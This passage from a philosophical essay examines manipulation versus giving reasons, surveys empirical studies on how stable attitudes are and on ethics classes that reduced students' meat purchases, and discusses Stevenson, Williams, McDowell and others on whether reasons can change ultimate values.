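### Manipulating with facts, inconsistencies, exemplars and stories

A manipulator can use any of the methods in the earlier sections. Gorin argues that a person can manipulate someone even while offering only facts and sound arguments. In his example, Jacques believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments he can find against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. James may have said nothing false and concealed no counter-argument. He is still plainly using his cousin's respect for argument to bring about his death, which counts against the possible objection that he is wicked but not manipulative.

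A manipulator who points out an inconsistency can choose which cases to present and in what order. The meat-eater's friend could get her to condemn crating a dog before he mentions pigs, knowing that she will want to stand by what she has said. An opponent could start with the mosquito she swatted and work up to the pig. Either could demand an immediate answer, leaving her no time to look for a difference between the cases. Rokeach's self-confrontation sessions are harder to classify. The tables he showed his students were genuine, but the experimenter supplied an unflattering interpretation of them, and without it the session had little effect on how students ranked equality. He was giving them a reason if he chose that interpretation because it helped them see something true about themselves. On Klenk's account, he was manipulating them if he would have settled for any remark that moved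 equality up the list. A campaigner could probably have produced much the same result with invented tables.

A person can pretend to be an exemplar. If the meat-eater's aunt went out to her hens on frosty nights only when she had a visitor to impress, her niece would see the same behaviour and admire it just as much. A manipulator can also skip the exemplar and appeal directly to the target's wish to be a certain kind of person, as Barnhill's vice-president does. The friend might tell the meat-eater that she is the only person he knows who really understands animals. She would then have to give up bacon to keep seeing herself that way.

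Stories need the least alteration to manipulate someone. The friend can pick the worst night on the worst farm he has heard of and describe it truthfully in the week her dog dies. If she is absorbed, she is unlikely to ask how many farms are like that. For cases where someone withholds evidence, Breakey proposes a "sunlight test", which is whether the method would still work if the listener understood it and agreed to it. The test can't catch nagging, which works even when done openly, but it suits stories well. The friend could tell her that he chose this farm because it was the worst, and how common such farms are. If he would rather she didn't know, he is probably relying on her not to ask.

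## How large and lasting the changes are

To judge any method, we first need to know how much adults change when nobody is trying to change them. Suppose the meat-eater's friend talks to her about pigs in March, and in June she tells him she no longer wants to eat bacon. He may have persuaded her, but she may already have been changing her mind, or may have answered differently on the day he asked.

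### How much people change anyway

Sociologists can find out whether changes last by asking the same people the same questions for years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 measures from the General Social Survey, which questioned the same Americans three times, two years apart, about matters such as politics, race, religion and how often they went to bars.

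If someone's answer changes between the first and second surveys, she may have changed her mind, or one of the answers may reflect a slip or a passing mood. The third survey helps to distinguish these cases. If she changed her mind, she will probably give the new answer again. But if her opinion is settled and one of her first two answers was a fluke, it is equally likely to have been either one, so her third answer has only about an even chance of matching her second.

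One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If these were all flukes, about 129 of the 257 would give the new answer again, and in fact 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change. (This may be an undercount. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would also have kept the new answer. But 37 people is still under 2 per cent.)

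They estimated that lasting change was below 1 per cent on most questions and never above 5 per cent. It was more common in public behaviour, such as going to church, than in private attitudes, and on some questions it was more common among younger adults. Their method can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, so it could miss a rapid change in a whole society's views. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) applied a different measure to 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and found that people often change, but generally not by much.

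Moral judgments waver a good deal in the short run. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked 241 people about six dilemmas like the trolley cases, and then asked them again one and two weeks later. On average, 14 per cent of people switched sides on a given dilemma in the first week and 12 per cent in the second. Rehren also analysed another team's data on more ordinary moral statements, such as whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money. Over two and a half years, between 13 and 20 per cent of people switched sides, which is hardly more than in a week. People who had switched once were much more likely to switch again, and open-minded people switched no more often than others. Most of them seem to have been wavering, not changing their minds for a reason. (The same wavering probably explains why some unaltered answers switched sides in Strandberg's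 choice-blindness experiment.)

Fewer studies have followed adults' values than their opinions, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that most of those lasted no more than three years. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that people's rankings relative to one another were almost as stable over three years as they are for personality traits. But a whole group can change while its members keep the same ranking, and in the same study people became less materialistic and less self-interested as they aged. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys that ran for much longer and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes a similar conflict in research on attitudes, with short-term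 surveys finding that lasting change is rare and long-term ones finding it after major life events.

Adults do change their values, but slowly, and more because of what happens to them than because of any single conversation. A method that gave even one person in twenty a lasting new view on a question would have a large effect by the standards of ordinary life.

### Teaching students about meat

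In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether a philosophy class could change what students eat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on what students bought, because he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but reported eating it about as often. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected students to buy substantially less meat.

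They divided 1,332 students in four large introductory classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering that factory farming causes. The students then discussed the argument in small groups for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video of factory farm footage in their own time. A third of those who answered the later questionnaire said they had watched all of it. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity.

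Students didn't know in advance which topic their group would cover, but the assignment was only partly random. The teaching assistants chose their own topics, and those who taught the meat groups were all vegetarians.

About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 food purchases by the 495 students who had paid with their student cards at some campus restaurants. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, which were more likely to be meals than snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

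A second measure found nothing. Every student got a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a well-advertised vegan menu, but only a third used it, and in both groups 90 per cent of those who did bought meat. (Kumar and May describe the experiment as if the vouchers had revealed the effect, but it was the card records that did.)

The charity group's article didn't seem to work at all. Its readers were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries, perhaps because they resented the argument or realised how much Singer counts as a luxury. The success of the class on meat doesn't mean that a good philosophical argument can be expected to work on every subject.

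A second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), tested how much the video had contributed. This time, all 730 students who attended were assigned Rachels. Half the discussion groups began with the video. The other half spent the whole 50 minutes on discussion, which the assistants were to keep fairly unemotional. The researchers balanced the two kinds of group by time and day. For comparison, they also looked at the purchases of 226 students who weren't taking any of the classes.

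The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 per cent at the start of term to 54 per cent a few days after the discussions. The video had no detectable effect on this share. It also did not make students more willing to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours; 36 per cent pledged after the video and 41 per cent without it.

What they bought tells a less clear story.

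| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: charity | 52% | 52% |
| First experiment: meat, optional video | 52% | 45% |
| Second experiment: not in the classes | 52% | 53% |
| Second experiment: meat, no video | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment: meat, video in class | 51% | 37% |

*Share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat.*

The video's large apparent effect is uncertain, because only 113 of the students in the second experiment had used their cards. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat's share fell from 30 to 21 per cent with the video and from 30 to 25 per cent without it, and the margins of error overlap widely. The fall without the video was only just statistically significant. The discussion probably reduced meat purchases on its own, and the footage may have reduced them further without changing anyone's stated opinion. If so, the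 footage may have worked as the short story about the sow did, by bringing a fact to mind at the counter.

Most of the assistants in the second experiment ate meat, and their students cut back by about as much as the vegetarians' students, so the students weren't just copying vegetarian assistants. Classmates may have had more influence. Between 5 and 79 per cent of students took the pledge, depending on the group, and in one group a student announced that they would pledge before the assistant had left the room.

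In the first experiment, the effect showed no sign of fading over at least several weeks, though there were few purchases late in the term. The pandemic prevented a longer follow-up of the second. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) followed 215 economics students for an academic year after some of them had a class on meat, health and the climate. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that, among those who had the class, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent and had roughly returned to its old level by the end of the year. The class covered the climate and the students' own health, not animal suffering, so this doesn't show that Rachels's readers went back to their old habits, but it is a reason not to assume that the change in them lasted.

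These results look fairly good compared with other attempts to get people to eat less meat. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants and found an average reduction of only 0.07 standard deviations. By a common conversion, the effects in the two philosophy experiments were between 0.1 and 0.2. Campaigns against only red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25, but Green and colleagues couldn't tell whether people ate less meat overall or switched to chicken.

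### Arguments, stories and personal experience

Researchers can compare arguments and stories more directly by giving people money and measuring how much of it they donate to charity. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) showed some people a version of Singer's pond argument and others an appeal with a picture of a single child in need. Both increased donations, with no significant difference between them, and combining them didn't raise donations significantly further.

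In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May compared arguments with a story about a child whose life a charity had improved. Participants then decided how much of a possible bonus to donate. Kumar and May cite these experiments as evidence that arguments can raise donations slightly, especially when they are as engaging as a story. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), Rehren and Blunden cite the same experiments as evidence that moral arguments, when they work, don't do so mainly by making people reason.

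Both readings are possible, because an argument that describes a drowning child gives the reader both a premise and a picture. Researchers could separate their effects by keeping the picture and varying only the quality of the argument, much as Paxton, Ungar and Greene did when they gave people strong and weak arguments about incest. If a weak argument with a vivid description of the child raised as much money as a strong one, Rehren and Blunden's reading would look much stronger.

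Stories have a clearer advantage when the goal is to earn an opponent's respect. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, ran 15 studies, including face-to-face conversations about guns and an analysis of comments on YouTube videos about abortion. People respected opponents more for describing personal experiences, particularly of being harmed, than for presenting facts, although they tended to expect that facts would earn an opponent's respect. One reason seems to be that personal experiences, like the canvassers' stories, are hard to dispute.

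This may still be consistent with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which language models changed more opinions with facts than with stories, because people can respect someone without agreeing with him. The meat-eater might think better of a vegetarian who told her about growing up beside a slaughterhouse, and still eat meat. But she would then be more likely to listen to his facts, as Phelps-Roper listened to her friends on Twitter.

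### What makes the methods hard to compare

Ranking methods such as evaluative conditioning and deep canvassing by the size of their effects might show which attitudes are easy to change more than which methods are good at changing them.

Most of these attitudes are also not values. Neither philosophy experiment measured how much students cared about animals. Rachels argues from the principle that causing pain requires a good reason, which most of his readers probably already accept. A student who gave up burgers because of his argument may have applied a value she already held to a new case, and the receipts would look the same if she had acquired a new value.

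Students may also have said what they thought a philosopher wanted to hear, even in an anonymous questionnaire. In the first experiment, agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly (−.13) with the share of meat in a student's later purchases. In the second, students who said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month still bought meat in 32 per cent of their larger purchases. The receipts are better evidence because students in the first experiment didn't know anyone would look at them. But the receipts leave out what students ate at home, and some students may have replaced meat with snacks rather than vegetarian meals.

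Effects can also shrink after researchers stop measuring them. Rokeach's students still ranked equality higher after more than a year, and some effects of deep canvassing lasted for months, whereas the shift from choice blindness had mostly gone within a week. Follow-up times differ so much between studies that nobody can say which method's effects last longest. If the effects of a class wear off in a year, they may still have lasted longer than those of a conversation that nobody followed up beyond a month.

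The fall from 52 to 45 per cent in the first experiment could mean that everyone bought slightly less meat, or that about one meat-eater in seven gave it up completely and nobody else changed. The second possibility would be far more interesting to anyone studying values. Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked by reading every purchase of the 38 students who had bought the least meat after the class. Only two were clearly vegetarians, and only one of those had bought meat beforehand. So most of the effect seems to have come from many students cutting back a little.

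Few other studies allow such a check. With only one rating before and one after, researchers can't tell a convert from one of Rehren's waverers, because both have crossed the middle of the scale. A comparison group shows how many more people crossed than would have anyway, but not which ones. To identify the converts, researchers need to question the same people several times afterwards, as the General Social Survey does, and very few persuasion experiments have done this.

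### Whether reasoning changes societies

Small effects on individuals could still add up to large changes in society. Over the last few generations, many societies have come to condemn slavery, treat women more equally and accept gay people, and Kumar and May think that moral reasoning contributed a good deal to these changes. Their best example is gay rights. Gay people are born into every kind of family, and others often don't know that they are gay. Many people therefore discovered that someone they already loved or admired was gay, and could then reason that if there was nothing wrong with that person, there was probably nothing wrong with gay strangers either. People are less likely to discover that someone they love or admire is of another race, because race is usually visible and segregation keeps many people from knowing members of other races well.

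The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against duelling, foot-binding and slavery were familiar long before those practices ended. This suggests that something other than argument ended them. Kumar and May accept that argument alone is not enough, but reply that it works slowly, through years of conversation, and works better once people can see a practical alternative. For example, the case against factory farming becomes harder to dismiss when there is a decent vegan restaurant nearby.

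Rehren and Blunden think nobody yet knows whether reasoning causes moral progress. They mainly criticise the theory Kumar developed with Richmond Campbell, in which consistency reasoning, informed by better factual beliefs, leads many people towards more inclusive and equal moral views. They complain that the psychological evidence Kumar and Campbell offer for it consists of three papers on the order in which people hear trolley cases. In one of these, the order moved judgments by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is a much smaller change than coming to believe that slavery is wrong, and trolley cases may be weak evidence about how views on slavery change.

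A change of half a point might be enough if people reasoned about the same question repeatedly and each change lasted. But Rehren and Blunden know of no research showing how often people reason about morality in daily life, or whether the resulting changes persist.

The historical evidence has other gaps. Suppose a country learned more about gay people over 30 years and also became more accepting of them. The people who learned more may not be the ones who became more accepting. Some may have become accepting first and learned more afterwards, by making gay friends. Rising prosperity or better education might have produced both changes. Even if learning caused acceptance, it may have done so through sympathy rather than reasoning. Research on contact between hostile groups suggests that contact reduces prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more sympathetic, and less by teaching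 them about the other group.

Some of these complaints don't apply to the philosophy classes, which dealt with a real moral question, had comparison groups, and changed what students did for at least a few weeks. But the students also heard their classmates' opinions and, in some groups, watched animals suffer on film, so it's unclear how much of the change came from reasoning. The issue was also one on which the researchers expected Californian students' opinions to be unstable.

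Rehren and Blunden make the stronger case about what the evidence shows so far, but they consider only whether reasoning changes large numbers of people directly. They set aside the possibility that it convinces a few people, whom others then follow out of admiration, conformity or respect for the law. That possibility fits the surveys better than direct change on a large scale, since adults seem to rarely change their views for good. Reasoning might also matter most among the young, who are still forming the views they will keep. To find out, researchers could follow people from their late teens for a decade or more and record what they argue about, with whom, and what they come to believe.

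## Whether reasons can change ultimate values

Suppose the meat-eater has given up chicken and her brother hasn't. They have visited the same poultry sheds and agree on all the facts. He is also consistent, since a stranger's dog in a crate bothers him no more than a hen does. But she counts a bird's miserable life as −10 and he counts it as −1, so he is still happy to eat chicken.

Experiments could show what would make a man who doesn't care about hens start caring about them. It might be a film, an admired colleague, or some future pill that makes people tender-hearted. But experiments can't show whether any of these would give him a reason to care. The pill would cause him to care without giving him a reason to, whereas the smell of smoke in his house would both cause him to leave and give him a reason to leave. The question is whether anything his sister told him could, like the smoke,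 give him a reason.

Hume would have said no, because the brother has made neither of the two mistakes that Hume thought could make a passion unreasonable.

### Stevenson on reasons and persuasion

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson defined a reason as any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter someone's attitudes. It alters them only if the hearer believes it and it matters to him.

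A reason sometimes bears logically on an attitude. If a man says he opposes every policy that burdens the poor, and then learns that a policy he favours burdens them, he has to give up either his principle or his support for the policy. More often the connection is only psychological, as when someone with no view of the policy hears the same fact and turns against it. Stevenson also counted appeals to authority and claims about where an attitude came from as reasons. On his account, if the sister tells her brother that he got his view of animals from a grandfather who was a butcher, she has given him a reason, provided she thinks it might change his attitude.

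He called all other verbal influence "persuasion", including metaphor, tone of voice, rhythm, repetition and persuasive definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says that Jones did the right thing and, when asked why, answers that Jones did his duty. The answer only expresses the speaker's approval again in different words.

Oya (2019), in *Classical Emotivism*, quotes Stevenson's example of two men arguing about whether a public dole would be good. Suppose they know everything the dole would lead to, but still disagree because one is poor and unemployed and the other is rich. The poor man may pour out his feelings until the rich man sees life differently and feels a new sympathy for the poor. Stevenson classed this as persuasion. He thought persuasion was "sometimes good and sometimes bad, depending upon the circumstances", and that most real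 arguments mix it with reasons.

On this view, the sister may still be able to change her brother's values, but not with reasons, because they already agree on the facts. Stevenson concluded that some moral disputes cannot be resolved rationally. Yale refused him tenure soon afterwards, apparently because of this conclusion.

His distinction between reasons and persuasion doesn't separate good influence from bad. A forged statistic seems to count as a reason, because it is a statement about a matter of fact, while a sincere plea counts as persuasion. The distinction is also hard to apply to his own example. If the poor man describes a morning in the queue for work, he is stating facts. Whether those facts give the rich man a reason depends on whether someone who already knows all the consequences of unemployment can still learn something from hearing what it is like.

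### Brandt's club

In 1950, Richard Brandt objected to Stevenson's theory with the example of a man who turns against socialized medicine because he realises that supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Brandt said that, on Stevenson's theory, this consideration is as ethically relevant as any other, since it changed the man's attitude. But people ordinarily think that some considerations are irrelevant even when they change someone's attitude. If the brother gave up chicken only because a woman he liked refused to go out with meat-eaters, his sister might be pleased, but she wouldn't think he had found a reason to care about hens.

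Stevenson replied that calling a reason relevant sometimes means saying that it ought to make a difference, which is itself an ethical judgment. He expected most people to judge that the club ought not to affect the man's view of medicine. But he thought his job as a theorist was only to understand how people argue, not to make such judgments.

This is a fair defence, since recording how people argue doesn't mean approving of every argument. But it doesn't help the sister much. She thinks a hen's misery ought to matter to her brother, and he thinks it should hardly matter. They now disagree in attitude about which considerations should count, and they have no further facts to settle it with.

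Stevenson also said little about what someone is doing when she judges that a consideration ought to count. Later philosophers in his tradition have tried to explain this. *Reasons, inescapability and persuasion* (Sinclair, 2016) offers a theory of what people mean when they cite moral reasons. The theory is meant to explain how such reasons can be inescapable, which means roughly that they still apply to someone who doesn't care about them.

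### MacIntyre's charge

Stevenson's theory is a form of emotivism, the view that moral judgments mainly express attitudes and influence other people's. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism erases the distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. To treat someone as an end, he thought, is to offer her what one takes to be good reasons and let her judge them, whereas to treat her as a means is to use whatever will work on her. Offering reasons in this way requires standards that don't depend on what either person wants. Without such standards, moral talk can only be an attempt to align other people's feelings and choices with one's own, so the sister is doing the same thing whether she explains her view or sulks.

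MacIntyre saw this attitude in the modern manager, who takes the organisation's goals as given and asks only how to get people to serve them. Some management writers recommended making sure that subordinates start from premises that lead to the conclusion their manager has already reached. The subordinates may then reason well, but the conclusion is not open to question.

Critics have called MacIntyre's reading of Stevenson a travesty. Mahon defends MacIntyre in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, partly by stressing that he was also giving a historical account. On that account, people lost their shared standards for moral argument after the Enlightenment, and emotivists mistook the result for a timeless truth about moral judgment.

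Stevenson's distinction between reasons and persuasion doesn't by itself answer the critics' charge, because it separates kinds of statement, not ways of treating people. A cynical manager can stick to facts because facts work best on his staff. Stevenson did write that moral argument can be an exchange of aims in which both people influence each other and are glad of it, and he didn't think of it as a contest in which each side tries to convert the other.

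Stevenson's successors, who call themselves expressivists, have a better answer. They agree that moral judgments express attitudes, and add that a person can have attitudes towards ways of influencing people. The sister may disapprove of tricks and pressure, even when she is the one using them and they would persuade her brother. Taking him to see a farm differs from showing him a forged video regardless of her values or the right theory of moral judgment, but her values lead her to condemn the forgery.

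One might object that manipulation would then stop being wrong if people stopped minding it. Brand Blanshard similarly argued that the agony of a rabbit caught in a trap for days is bad even if nobody disapproves of it. An expressivist can agree. When she considers a world where nobody cares about trapped rabbits, she disapproves of what happens to them there, and she can likewise condemn manipulation in a world where nobody minds it. Her theory is about what it is to think something bad, and doesn't imply that her thinking so makes it bad.

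MacIntyre could still ask what standard the brother should use to judge his sister's reasons. If he uses his own values, her reasons can correct his derived values but may not affect his ultimate ones. It then seems that she has to manipulate him or give up trying to change his ultimate values.

But the poor man in Stevenson's example could also invite the rich man to stay with him for a week, and tell him frankly that he hopes the visit will change him. If the rich man accepts, nobody has tricked or pressured him, even if he comes away with a sympathy that no argument gave him. The expressivist reply therefore answers the charge that, if emotivism is true, all moral influence is manipulative, but it doesn't show that such a visit gives the rich man a reason.

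Peter Geach pointed out a different problem for emotivism, which concerns moral argument. Suppose the meat-eater's friend argues, "If it is wrong to crate a dog, it is wrong to crate a sow. It is wrong to crate a dog. Therefore, it is wrong to crate a sow." Someone can accept the first sentence without disapproving of anything. So if "wrong" means disapproval in the second sentence, it seems to mean something else in the first, and that change of meaning would make the argument invalid. Yet the argument is obviously valid. Stevenson has a partial reply. He thought a word's meaning was a standing tendency to express attitudes, much as coffee has a tendency to keep people awake. A word could keep that tendency in a sentence where it isn't expressing an attitude, but he would still have to explain how the tendency makes the argument valid.

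### Williams on internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his present motivations could motivate him to do it. Williams called such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to a person whatever his motivations, and Williams doubted that there are any.

Williams understood motivations broadly, to include desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of judging people. He also held that a false belief can make someone think he has a reason when he doesn't. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

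Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than finding means to an end. A person may work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, or settle what would make an evening entertaining. He may also lose a desire when he imagines what he wants in more detail, or gain one when he imagines something new.

Williams took his main example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave comes from a long line of soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army. He hates everything about military life. His relatives might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they wouldn't take this back if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist.

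Owen's family might still give a stirring speech that makes him want to enlist and believe that he had a reason to all along. But that isn't enough for someone who believes in external reasons, because Owen is supposed to change his mind by thinking correctly. If his thinking starts from something he already cares about, he had an internal reason. If it doesn't, Williams couldn't see how thinking would give him a new motivation. He therefore called it "bluff" to suggest that Owen is irrational. A critic can still call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and may be right.

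The sister may therefore be able to give her brother a reason after all. He is fond of her, he despises bullies, and he once sat up all night with a sick cat. Suppose that thinking hard about one night in a hen's life would lead him to count its misery as −6. If they put the chance of severe suffering at 60 per cent, the chicken dinner is then worth 2 − (0.6 × 6) = −1.6 to him, and he gives it up. On Williams's account, he had a reason to care more about hens even before he thought about this. Dai's formula does not allow for such a change, but Williams expected deliberation to add to a person's motivations and take some away. Wilson (2016), who offers a qualified defence of Williams in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, describes the set of motivations as "extendible".

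Someone could reply that −6 was the brother's real value all along, but Ammann's objection to such replies applies here too.

The neighbour, who gives animals no weight at all, may be different. If nothing he cares about could lead him to care about hens, then on Williams's view he has no reason to. But Williams warned that we can seldom know this about anyone. When someone insists that he doesn't care about his health, we may still say he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. The sister may be making a similar optimistic guess when she tells the neighbour that he has a reason to care, and she can test it by talking to him.

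Many philosophers think this lets people like the neighbour off too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) sets out the difficulty using Hitler. Three claims look plausible separately:

- Ordering a genocide is wrong whatever a person wants.
- An act is wrong for someone only if he has a reason not to do it.
- He has a reason not to do it only if that would serve some desire of his.

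Together, these claims imply that if none of Hitler's desires counted against the genocide, it wasn't wrong for him to order it. Some philosophers give up the first claim. Others, such as Philippa Foot in 1972, give up the second, and can then say that Hitler acted wrongly even if he had no reason to act otherwise. Most objectors prefer to give up the third.

Michael Smith offers a way to connect reasons to desires without making them depend on what each person happens to want. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposes that if people had full information and resolved every conflict among their desires, they would all end up wanting the same things. Richard Joyce replies that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they start with. The brother and sister seem to support Joyce, since they agree on the facts and are consistent, but still disagree. Smith could answer that they have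 compared only a few animals and are far from finishing the process. Nobody has ever finished it, so his claim is hard to refute or rely on.

### McDowell on conversion

John McDowell replied to Williams in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995). He agreed that someone who comes to see an external reason must end up considering the matter correctly, but denied that they must get there by deliberating from their old motivations. They might need something more like a conversion, an intelligible change in outlook that their previous concerns didn't guide. If they then see the matter correctly, McDowell saw no objection to saying that they have become aware of a reason they had all along.

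Suppose the brother looks after his aunt's hens for a month while she is in hospital. He does it as a favour and expects to be bored. By the end he minds what happens to them, and he can't reconstruct any argument that took him from his old concerns to the new one. If hens matter as much as his sister thinks, McDowell can say that the month opened his eyes. (Callard's music student also acts for a value she can't yet grasp, but she sets out to acquire it, and the brother was only doing a favour.)

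Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External reasons and ethical life"), defends a similar view. He argues that conversion is a different psychological mechanism from deliberation, and that beliefs about reasons acquired through conversion can by themselves motivate a person. He may be right about the mechanism. But thought reform wasn't ordinary deliberation either, so a different mechanism doesn't show that the change led to the truth.

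It is also hard to say which conversions count. If any change counted, the brother would have a reason to do whatever he would want after a lobotomy. McDowell rules this out by requiring that the convert come to consider things correctly. But if Owen Wingrave woke one morning loving the regiment, his family would say that he had come to consider things correctly.

Williams replied that McDowell's account overlooks the individual. If the standard is how a virtuous person would see things, it may be a bad guide for everyone else. A temperate man can safely go to a party with plenty of wine, but a man who can never stop at one glass has a reason to stay home. McDowell can answer this by counting the second man's weakness as part of his circumstances, much as Railton's fully informed Lonnie considers what would be good for the actual, dehydrated Lonnie. But McDowell still needs a way to tell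 a true conversion from a false one.

*The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (2019) suggests a partial answer, that whether a conversion can be justified depends partly on the mechanism that produced it. The brother spent a month in daily contact with the animals he came to care about, and he could keep checking his impressions against them. Those of Lifton's prisoners who changed did so because of exhaustion and fear, which have nothing to do with whether communism is right. So a bad mechanism can give someone grounds to distrust a conversion. A good mechanism gives much weaker grounds to trust one, because Owen could also come to love the army after a month of close, honest contact with soldiers.

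### What moral realism adds

Moral realists believe that some moral judgments are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist would say that the brother and sister agree about farms but still disagree about one fact, which is how much a hen's suffering matters. If the sister is right about it, her brother gets closer to the truth as he moves from −1 towards −10, but if he is right, she was closer before she gave up chicken.

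This gives realists a simple account of the difference between improving and merely changing. It also explains how a person could be mistaken even after reflecting as well as anyone can. Stevenson tried to allow for moral mistakes too. He suggested that when people admit that some things they approve of may not be right, they show that they are prepared to change on further reflection, because they may not yet have considered everything that ought to sway them. But he thought that replying "that's true" to a moral judgment is a way of repeating it. Oya objects that this isn't truth in the ordinary sense, and a realist would agree.

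None of this gives the sister a way to persuade her brother. They could settle a disagreement about how much ammonia was in a shed by checking a meter they both trusted, but they have no such meter for how much hens matter. She can tell him that her view is true, but he already knows she believes it, and he can say the same about his own.

The philosopher G. E. Moore believed that goodness was a real property, though not one that science could study, and that people recognised it by intuition. He thought that when two people seemed to disagree about what was good, they must be considering different facts, and that the remedy was to describe the situation until both saw it fully. His friend John Maynard Keynes later recalled that, in practice, the person who won these discussions was the one who could speak with the greatest appearance of "clear, undoubting conviction". Moore would gasp in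 disbelief at opinions he rejected, and the writer Lytton Strachey would fall grimly silent.

Keynes's story suggests that people who are sure there is a moral truth can be as ready as anyone else to win arguments by pressure. MacIntyre thought it showed that Moore's circle had only been expressing their preferences. It doesn't prove that, because people also gasp and sulk when they argue about history, and there are still facts about history.

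Realists and expressivists can both recommend better methods, such as comparing cases, imagining the hen's life, and asking whether self-interest has distorted anyone's judgment. The siblings have already used some of these. Realism may give the sister more hope that her brother will eventually agree with her, and it should also make her wonder whether she is the one who is wrong. Stevenson didn't think believing in an objective moral truth would make stubborn disputes easier to resolve. He told people who cared about altruism that they would have to fight for it, with clear reasons and with the words "right" and "wrong". Even if there is a truth about how much hens matter, the sister will still have to take her brother back to the sheds or ask him to look after the hens for another month.

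## When it is right to change another person's values

The sister could get quicker results by lying. Suppose her brother is devoted to their aunt, and she falsely tells him that the aunt, before going into hospital, begged the family to stop eating birds. He gives up chicken out of loyalty, and over the next couple of years he comes to care about hens for their own sake. He is no worse off, and if hens matter as much as his sister thinks, his values have improved. Most people would still say that she shouldn't have lied, but it is harder than it seems to explain why.

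### What is wrong with manipulation

Manipulation often harms people, for example by trapping them in bad contracts or keeping them with an abusive partner. But few philosophers think harm is the only thing wrong with it. If it were, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, manipulating people for their own good would never be wrong. Sunstein (2025) gives a subtler argument from welfare in *Evaluating Manipulation*. Manipulation lets an outsider make a choice that someone else must live with, and the outsider probably knows less about that person's life. This is a good reason to be wary of manipulators in general, but it hardly applies to the sister, who has known her brother all his life and is acting for the sake of the hens.

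Sunstein also argues that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, which roughly means running their own lives by their own judgment. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has relatively little to do with why manipulation is wrong. She says a manipulator doesn't take away the other person's choice, and his plan usually depends on that person making one. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't want a life free of manipulation, because that would rule out much of courtship, including feigned indifference and carefully chosen poetry. For Buss, a seducer goes wrong when he treats the other person as a character in his plot.

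Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. The brother, for example, has chosen to honour his aunt's wishes and wrongly believes he is doing so every time he turns down chicken. Defenders can also say that an autonomous person would accept only harmless manipulation in courtship. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, and that manipulation may also be wrong because it breaks the terms of a relationship. Siblings discussing a sick relative rely on each other for the truth, unlike poker players.

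Other philosophers say that a manipulator treats a person as a device. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason if it works better than a good one. For Renzo, manipulation is wrong because it uses another person's judgment for the manipulator's own ends. The brother reasons well from what his sister told him. He loves his aunt, she has asked for something, and he can easily do it. His sister's plan relies on his loyalty and good sense, which is probably why he would feel used if he found out.

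Renzo argues that this explanation covers even a man who tricks his wife into keeping a resolution she made herself, because he is still imposing an end of his own, which is that she should achieve hers. The man leaves her no say in whether or how to go on with it.

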